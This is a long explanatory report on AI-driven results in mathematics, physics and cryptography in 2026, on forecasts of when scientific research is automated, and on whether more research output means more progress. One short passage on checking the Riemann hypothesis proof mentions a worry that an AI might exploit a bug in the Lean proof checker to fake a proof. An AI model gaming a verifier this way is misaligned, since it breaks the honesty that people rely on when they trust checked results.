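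Stronger results in mathematics came in May. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI cites this as a significant autonomous contribution by AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems on its own the same month, according to a timeline on Lean's website.

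The company Axiom's system takes a problem that researchers give it in ordinary language, translates it into Lean, and looks for a proof. People then write the explanation that a journal needs.

In July, AI helped disprove two long-standing conjectures, one 153 years old, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. OpenAI's ten results followed on August 1. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found the arguments and people worked with it to turn them into manuscripts (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

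### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one agent with one prompt. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts. The model also built on mathematics written by people, and DePue's *Cited by AGI* counts 9,399 human authors in the manuscripts' bibliographies.

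The most surprising result concerned the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the possible region. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result, so it isn't typical.

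Some mathematicians recognised their own methods in the AI's solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes replacing one kind of geometric object with another, a trick he had used in several papers. The model used this trick to solve two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. He calls the solutions "deeply creative", so building on known methods doesn't seem to make the results less original.

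The success rate was much lower than the headline suggests. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems the model tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much the other prompts helped.

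Still, 6% of 4,000 is more than 230 solved problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

### What "checked in Lean" means

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). The three withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

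About 45% of the manuscripts had Lean code, but the code didn't always prove what the manuscript said, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves a 1960 conjecture about algebra, but its Lean code covers only a consequence that appears partway through.

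Small slips in a formal statement can also change its meaning. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version cannot be proved in Lean, but a different slip might make the statement trivially true. Buzzard thinks OpenAI's formal proofs will probably pass these tests, but in November nobody had yet run the tests on many of the proofs.

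A third problem arose with OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result concerns whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't correspond to its written proof. A valid Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that a different written argument is correct.

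### Local smoothing

On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the 1991 local smoothing conjecture. A wave can focus sharply at one moment, as light does behind a lens, but it can't stay that concentrated. The conjecture describes how much smoother the wave must be when averaged over time.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the written proof and a Lean version that followed a day later. The result matters partly because it implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a shape can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The models produced the proof after people had posed the conjecture and spent decades proving partial results.

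### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis limits the error in the usual formula for the number of primes below x to about x^(1/2), or around 10¹² at x = 10²⁴. OpenAI's October result implies only a limit of about x^(7/8), which allows an error of around 10²¹ at the same x, about a billion times larger.

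Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude through repeated attempts and that his expertise played a major role. By his own account, retold in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he led the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

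He published 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof, because the drafts that Claude wrote ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers checked the code in about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main library.
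- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check was meant to rule out a bug in Lean. AI had helped people find several such bugs during 2026, and some users worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had never seen an AI try this without being told to. But he had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

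On the same day, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it. A formal proof hundreds of times as long was easier to trust but far harder to understand.

### A record that changed hands

An elliptic curve is a curve defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rational solutions are the points whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two of these points usually meets the curve at a third rational point, so a few points can generate many others. The rank is, roughly, the smallest number of points needed to generate all the rest.

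In September 2026 Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31, beating the previous record of at least 29. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that the search took days. The previous advance had taken people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. A month after Claude's discovery, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, reported that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li "have the record again" with a curve of rank at least 32.

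All these searches combined AI with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI made this human method much more productive but did not settle the deeper question of whether ranks have a limit. The record is also easy to check without Lean. *Rank ≥ 32* lists the curve's 32 points, and anyone can check that they satisfy the equation and run a standard calculation to show that none is redundant.

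### Thirty-two of the top hundred

Individual successes don't show how fast mathematics as a whole is advancing. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) tried to measure this with existing lists of open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and concluded that discovery had probably sped up but that the amount was hard to measure.

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year and the most in any single year was four.

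No AI company chose this list, so the count is more informative than any company's own selection. But the ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how difficult or important it is. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy AI help, so it measures how much faster people and AI are solving problems together rather than how many AI could solve alone.

Most of AI's results were proofs of general statements or other positive answers, although some mathematicians thought AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Their view was plausible because a single example can disprove a general claim and a computer can search through a great many. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release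 (78 of 372).

On December 4 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a counterexample, a space that can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also states in its papers that there are infinitely many such spaces.

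### Physics calculations and a broken signature scheme

In theoretical physics, the best evidence is about calculations rather than discoveries. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers then realised that the errors were in the human solutions. Because people chose and precisely stated every problem, the test didn't cover another part of a physicist's work, deciding which calculations are worth doing.

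In cryptography, AI has had more immediate practical effects. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, reduces the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

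In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expected practical uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, which is how pure mathematics has usually become useful.

### Who gets the credit?

The most famous result is not the most autonomous. The grades below use the 0-to-5 autonomy scale. AI supplies some of the core ideas at grade 1 and all of them at grade 2. At grade 3, AI or a program also checks the answer.

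| Result | What AI contributed | What people contributed | Rough grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | A literature search | The solutions | 0 |
| Curves of rank 30 and 31 | A faster search | The search technique | 0 to 1 |
| Riemann hypothesis | A crucial late idea and the formal proof | The problem, the direction and many of the attempts | 1 |
| HAWK | Much of the work on the attack | One researcher's help | 1 to 2 |
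| October results without Lean proofs | The solutions | The problems and prompts | 2 |
| October results with full Lean proofs | The solutions and formal proofs | The problems and prompts | 3 |

The grade for the Riemann hypothesis depends on how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. It should be higher if a less expert user could have reached the proof with the same model. Nobody has tested this, and readers can't tell from the published code, which contains the proof but not the conversations that led to it.

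The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules predate AI, and in early December it hadn't decided who should receive the money, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

Other disputes are about AI companies' behaviour. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) covers a September controversy over OpenAI's work on a problem related to twin primes, on which a person had just set a record. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thought this objection was weak because mathematicians rarely wait for permission to prove things, but he agreed that AI companies should behave better.

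DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the release itself. They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and used it, and that releasing hundreds of manuscripts at once uses up the attention this requires. Lean weakens their argument about correctness, since mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before anyone had read it, but it doesn't show which of the other results are worth reading.

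### Why mathematics came first

When checking takes little effort, a model can learn from far more attempts than people could grade, and can later fail many times on a new problem without misleading anyone. Other mathematicians can also rely on a result without trusting whoever produced it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the lack of such a guarantee a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally check every result they use.

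But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean code, and the proof of local smoothing existed a day before its Lean version. The models could evidently reason well enough to find some long proofs without a program checking each step.

Mathematics has other advantages. Nearly everything a mathematician needs is in writing, the famous problems already have precise statements, and the work doesn't have to wait for experiments. It also helped at first that few people had tried the more obscure Erdős problems, many of which Bloom had suspected modern techniques could solve. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years.

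These results are good evidence that AI can do the difficult reasoning in any science. They are weaker evidence that it can replace experiments, because a formal proof settles whether a theorem is true, whereas a correct calculation may still be wrong about the world. GNoME's calculations could be correct and still predict an ordered crystal that turns out to be disordered when made. Theoretical physics is somewhere in between. Physicists could check the new amplitude formula against known rules, but a new theory of matter proposed by an AI would still have to be tested by experiment.

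## Whether automated science comes before general human-level AI

Forecasters disagree about whether automated science will come before general human-level AI (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), after it, or piece by piece. In 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but people at OpenAI still had to help it through many research tasks that would take a person half a day. This combination would be surprising if science were the last and hardest thing for AI to learn.

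Automated science can come after general human-level AI only if general AI is defined as doing most tasks, rather than every task, better than people. AI that did every task better than people could already do research.

### The case for research first

AI companies are trying to automate research, and OpenAI has set a date for an automated AI researcher. The companies have a strong incentive, because better AI research helps them build everything else. They also employ the people who do this job now and keep records of their code and experiments, while for most other jobs they have less to work with.

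Many research results are also easy to check, so developers can train AI by rewarding correct ones. This helps more with proofs and code than with other research. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in benchmark scores may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Finally, automating research may require fewer abilities than automating the whole economy. A mathematician doesn't have to calm a patient or drive a truck. Karnofsky allowed for this possibility when he chose PASTA rather than AGI as his milestone.

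But needing fewer abilities doesn't guarantee that automated science will come first. AI could match people at most tasks and still fail at the hardest ones, but research isn't fully automated until AI can do its hardest step. If AI could do everything in a laboratory except decide what to study, the laboratory would still need people.

### The case for research last

Tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for AI. Chess was an early example, and the theorems AI proved in 2026 are a much better one. AI may therefore automate research before many other kinds of work, even though few people can do original research and those who can have usually trained for many years.

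Research can also require physical skill and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. This is a good reason to expect chemistry to be automated later than office work, but a weaker reason to expect it to be automated later than plumbing or surgery, which also require both.

Delayed feedback is a more serious difficulty, because it affects even research done entirely on computers. A scientist may wait ten years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, while an office assistant finds out within a day whether a meeting room was free. Scientists also choose only a few dozen problems in a career, so there are few examples to train an AI on. Erdil and Barnett also expect most ordinary jobs to be automated before science.

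### Many tasks, many dates

A third position is that the question has no single answer, because science and ordinary jobs both consist of many tasks that machines take over at different times. In science, machines have long done most of the calculation, and AI now searches the literature and proves theorems, but people still choose most of the problems.

This is true, but it predicts very little without a rule for which tasks AI learns first. A reasonable rule is that AI first learns tasks whose results are quick to check and whose background knowledge is already written down. The last tasks AI learns in research and in office work might then be much the same, such as running a long project with a vague goal. If so, the two milestones could arrive close together.

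### What AI researchers expected

The AI Impacts survey of late 2023 is the largest source of dates forecast by experts. Grace and colleagues asked 774 of the 2,778 respondents about jobs. A job counted as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone used the machines.

Respondents estimated when four jobs could be automated: retail salesperson, truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. In the published results, Grace and colleagues place AI researcher last. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of automation by about 2035 for truck drivers, and by some point between 2050 and 2116 for AI researchers.

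Respondents also named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Computer and mathematical jobs came up most often (91 answers), followed by jobs in the natural and social sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have put that job in their minds, and because people may overrate the difficulty of their own work.

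An earlier survey also put surgeon third and AI researcher last, but it put truck drivers before salespeople. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. The table shows how many years they expected it to take for each job to have a 50% chance of being automated, by the region where they took their first degree.

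| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All jobs | 131 | 169 | 104 |

The Asian figures can't all be right, because they give a later date for AI researchers than for "all jobs", which include AI researchers. The 2023 survey has a similar problem. Respondents asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, which would include an AI researcher's tasks, but those asked about jobs gave a later date for AI researchers.

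The format of the questions also changed the dates a lot. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. People asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance that AI could do every task typically said 20 years away. People asked for the probability by fixed years typically gave 30% for 20 years away and reached 50% only at 40. Merging the answers about tasks and jobs gives a median of 2073. Many people were almost certain that machines could do every job by 2100 and many others were almost certain that they couldn't, so a single date hides most of the disagreement.

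The order of the four jobs is more reliable than the dates, at least as a record of opinion, because the same people answered about all four. But the order has been changing. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecasts for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons moved later, while the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier. In one of the two question formats, the AI researcher forecast moved about 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone, compared with about six years for surgeons and almost none for truck drivers.

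### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys cover general AI more than automated research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 by a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

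Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Those occupations include mathematician and AI researcher, so this AGI would do most research work. But the remaining 10% of tasks could include choosing what to study. AI could meet the definition while people still set the direction of research, so the 2050 date isn't a forecast for automated science.

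In a more relevant survey, reported in August by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI R&D would make effective compute grow three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is a different measure but makes both figures look low.

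Both groups of forecasters on the panel have tended to underestimate AI on tasks that are easy to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though this was only 5 problems out of 15. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR had already reported a model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

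### How the 2023 forecasts look now

The 2023 survey also covered separate research tasks, which allow a better test. AI has to do each task without further human input.

| Task | Year of 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | AI reproduces many published methods |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Electricians still do this |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 2042 | AI writes full papers, mostly on problems from earlier ones |
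| Routinely choose and prove theorems for top journals | 2045 | AI proves them, but people usually choose them |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done |

The researchers expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a famous problem, but it solved a famous problem first. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November, doesn't strictly count because Alpöge guided the search, but some of OpenAI's October results probably do.

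They also expected AI to choose and prove publishable theorems before it solved a famous problem. That order would make sense if only difficulty mattered, since most published theorems are easier to prove than famous ones. But famous problems are already precisely stated and considered important, so AI doesn't need to choose them. This fits the idea that AI will automate different research tasks at different times, and that it will automate choosing problems late.

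The half-day tasks at OpenAI are weak evidence about which milestone will come first. AI needed help with them, so it couldn't yet replace a researcher, as people who expect research to be automated last would have predicted. But accountants and office managers also have to work for half a day without someone stepping in to help, so if AI can't do that reliably, it isn't ready for most ordinary jobs either.

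### Four kinds of work

Whether research comes before general AI depends a great deal on the field. The waiting times below are rough.

| Work | Time to find out whether an attempt worked | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical science | Minutes to weeks for a proof or calculation | Almost none |
| AI research | Hours to months | Very little, once the chips are running |
| Laboratory science | Days to years | A lot |
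| Manufacturing | Days for a part, years for a new factory | Most of it |

**Theoretical science** will probably be automated first, and mathematics may be partly automated already. If every mathematician stopped work tomorrow, a simple program could keep giving AI the next problem from a list, and some of the solutions would be correct. By Cotra's test, mathematics may have reached adequacy, the point at which AIs alone make some progress. It is much less clear that they would invent new theories or good new problems once the lists ran short. In physics, AIs alone may make similar progress on calculations, but not on new theories of nature, which have to wait for experiments.

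**AI research** seems likely to be automated next, after mathematics. Companies are putting more effort into AI research, but bad judgment does more damage there. A failed attempt at a theorem might waste a few hundred dollars, whereas a badly chosen training run can tie up chips that the company needed for something else. A company can't try everything, so research taste matters more. AI research could still follow mathematics quickly, or even come first, since several forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

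Laboratory science will probably be automated later because it needs robots or human technicians, and because many experiments take a long time. AI could plan experiments and analyse the results for years while people still do the physical work, such as preparing samples.

**Manufacturing** without people will probably come last. Factories have used robots for decades, but people still install, repair and adjust the machines, and a chip factory depends on mines, chemical plants and power stations that need people too. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also puts AI production after AI research. She expects automated AI research to produce systems that learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, automating production would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. She may be too optimistic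 about tacit knowledge, but her argument is a good reason to think that automating AI research could speed up the automation of everything after it.

General human-level AI will probably come after automated AI research but before automated laboratory science. Automated AI researchers could work on whatever abilities AI still lacked, and general human-level AI doesn't require the physical skills that laboratory work does. PASTA, read strictly, includes laboratory work, so it would come after general human-level AI. This order is a judgment, and it would be wrong if research taste turned out to be much harder for AI than ordinary office work.

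### If the milestones are years apart

If automated AI research comes first, job statistics would give little warning, so forecasters would need information from inside AI companies. A law that took effect when AI could do most jobs might also come too late to cover the period of fastest change.

The forecaster would also have to revise every later date. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2029. They think general AI has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 if that happens, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Their overall chance of general AI by the end of 2031 should then be 36% (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 10%). If they say 15% instead, they imply that general AI would probably not arrive by then even if AI research were automated by the end of 2029, because its chance in that case could be at most 37.5% (15% ÷ 40%).

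AI researchers disagree about how much automating R&D would speed up technological progress. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 respondents assessed the argument that AI doing nearly all R&D could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About 53% considered the argument at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct, and 47% considered it unlikely.

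If general AI comes first, the warning signs would be much more public, because AI would take over a lot of office work while research still depended on a limited number of people with good judgment. Governments would have more time to respond before science sped up, but forecasters could mistake widespread automation for proof that a scientific explosion was about to begin.

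## Whether more research output means more scientific progress

A forecaster who sees AI produce thousands of theorems and papers could also conclude too soon that science has sped up. Karnofsky defined PASTA by its ability to speed up science and technology, but most of the available evidence is about output, such as solved problems and predicted crystals. Critics have several reasons to think output is the wrong measure, and some would still apply if AI could do everything a scientist does.

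### Results that nobody understands

Volunteers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, but Alpöge published no version that a person could read. By the mathematician Henry Cohn's standards, a result like this leaves most of the work undone. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that the main value of academic mathematics is understanding, though answers can be useful.

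Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar complaint in September 2026. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), explains that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can now produce a solution without the new ideas or the simplification. Terence Tao, who signed the declaration, argues in the slides for his lecture *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) that counting solved problems was a good proxy for progress when proofs were scarce but is a bad one now that they are abundant.

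Solving problems faster than people can absorb the solutions might slow a field down. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) gives an example that didn't involve AI. William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. Interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and there was less credit left to win. Thurston later thought that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed, though this is only his account of a single field.

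Tao explained his view most fully in recent times on the podcast Hard Fork in late November 2026. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said AI companies treat proofs as an unwanted by-product of training and release them after "minimal cleanup". He said the models solve open problems but can't explain their proofs, and that the resulting papers often open no new directions.

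In the same interview he called AI "a wonderful tool" and proposed Big Math, modelled on the large collaborations of physics. Teams of people and AIs would map thousands of problems at once, and doctoral students could lead ambitious projects because AI would help them get started on a hard topic quickly. Proof checkers make such teams practical. As Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains, a team can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and recombine them, confident that every piece is correct. Tao's two opinions are consistent because he objects to how companies use AI, not to AI doing mathematics. People would still be responsible for understanding the work, so Big Math could speed mathematics up enormously without being PASTA.

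### Does anyone need to understand?

Technology can advance without much understanding. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a good theory of how heat produces work, and biologists use AlphaFold's protein structures although its predictions come without explanations. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that in weather forecasting or making new materials, the aim is a practical result.

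Cohn replies that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. This is a strong argument against relying on AI that only answers people's questions. It is weaker against PASTA, which would choose its own questions, so the AI would need that understanding but people might not.

People would then depend on things they couldn't check. Tao's example is an air traffic control system that runs on mathematics no human understands. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) see the same danger in AI R&D and propose a kind of oral exam. Auditors would pick a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, development that depended on it would stop until they could.

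AI might also do the explaining. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi says he finds language models useful for explaining mathematics unfamiliar to him (Idrissi, 2026). But explaining known mathematics is easier than explaining a new proof whose drafts run to 250,000 pages. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, expected the results in OpenAI's manuscripts to be true but thought it remained to be seen whether any of the proofs would give readers understanding and intuition.

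This objection affects the definition of the milestone only if human understanding is part of science. In that case, AI can never automate all of science. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to a forklift at a gym, which can lift the weights but can't do anyone's exercise. Karnofsky was mainly interested in consequences such as cheaper energy and better computers, which require only that the results work.

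### Five hundred times as many papers

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on what science is for. Researchers published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by the available measures progress was constant or slowing. The two call this the production-progress paradox and think AI will probably make it worse.

No measure of progress is very good, so they combine several:

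- Disruptive papers make up a shrinking share of the total. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it was based on. Changing citation habits could explain some of the decline, and by this measure even AlphaFold isn't disruptive.
- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money went into the later ones.
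- In 1970, about 90% of the prizewinning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015 the figure was 50%, which could mean that big discoveries are rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them.

Together these are decent evidence that each researcher now contributes less to progress, as Bloom and colleagues also found. They are weaker evidence that total progress has slowed, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge.

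In the growth equation, progress slows because ideas get harder to find, so it needs more researchers, which AI could supply. Kapoor and Narayanan think this only partly explains the slowdown, because new fields such as genetics keep bringing new easy questions. They suspect that the volume of papers also contributes. Scientists can read only so much, so when more papers appear, they rely on famous ones and are more likely to miss unusual ideas. Careers also depend on the number of papers published, which discourages risky projects. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, λ, the benefit of adding researchers, could be close to zero or even negative in a crowded field. AI that only made papers easier to write would then slow science down.

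They describe two other ways this could happen. The first is through errors in research. Their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), sent to two US senators, reports flaws in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A common mistake was training a model on the test data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The second is through wrong theories that still predict accurately. Astronomers kept the Earth-centred model of the planets working by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. The Sun-centred model replaced it because it was far simpler, not because it predicted better. AI that is very good at making such adjustments could keep a wrong theory in use for longer.

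One reader replied that the essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the leaders of AI companies are predicting something very different. This is a good reply in the case of PASTA, because limited attention is a human problem and AI scientists could read every paper in their field. PASTA must also speed up science by definition, so a system that produced only papers wouldn't qualify. The essay's argument therefore doesn't undermine the definition, but it gives reason to doubt that AI would speed up science if it automated only the writing and the analysis.

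The gap between research output and progress may also be temporary. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares the present to the productivity paradox, when companies bought many computers but productivity barely rose. American productivity growth eventually picked up in the late 1990s.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The largest study of this question, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

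To measure breadth, they used another model to place each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The AI papers covered a region 4.63% smaller in diameter than the others did, and the difference appeared in all six sciences.

Papers that cited the same earlier study cited one another 22% less often when that study had used AI. Scientists seemed to gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. However, individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

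Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happens mainly because AI works best where data are plentiful. Scientists who use it therefore move towards topics with plenty of data and away from those with little, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. Adding papers on closely related topics to a field doesn't shrink the area that the rest of the field covers, unless the researchers who wrote them would otherwise have studied something more unusual. The study can't show whether they would have, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data is also older than language models, and they call their results for the newest systems preliminary.

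By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and receive more citations, although this depends heavily on how scientists use it. Both studies could be right, since each paper can be new in some way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same areas.

This objection is about the effects of today's tools. AI that could run its own experiments could collect data where none exist, and Hao and colleagues recommend developing roughly this kind of AI. But companies also train AI on problems that are easy to score, so it may keep favouring such problems even with a laboratory.

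### Who will check it all?

Screening new papers is already becoming a bottleneck. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026 (Avasthi, 2026), twice as many as two years earlier. The previous doubling took eight years, from about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 (Torres, *No. 028*, 2026). On October 1 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, but 42,000 papers still arrived that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi objects that the time of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record.

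Conferences have the same problem. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Some reviewers have responded by having AI write their reviews. The science writer Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that a detection company judged about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, to be entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but even half that figure would be a large share of the reviews.

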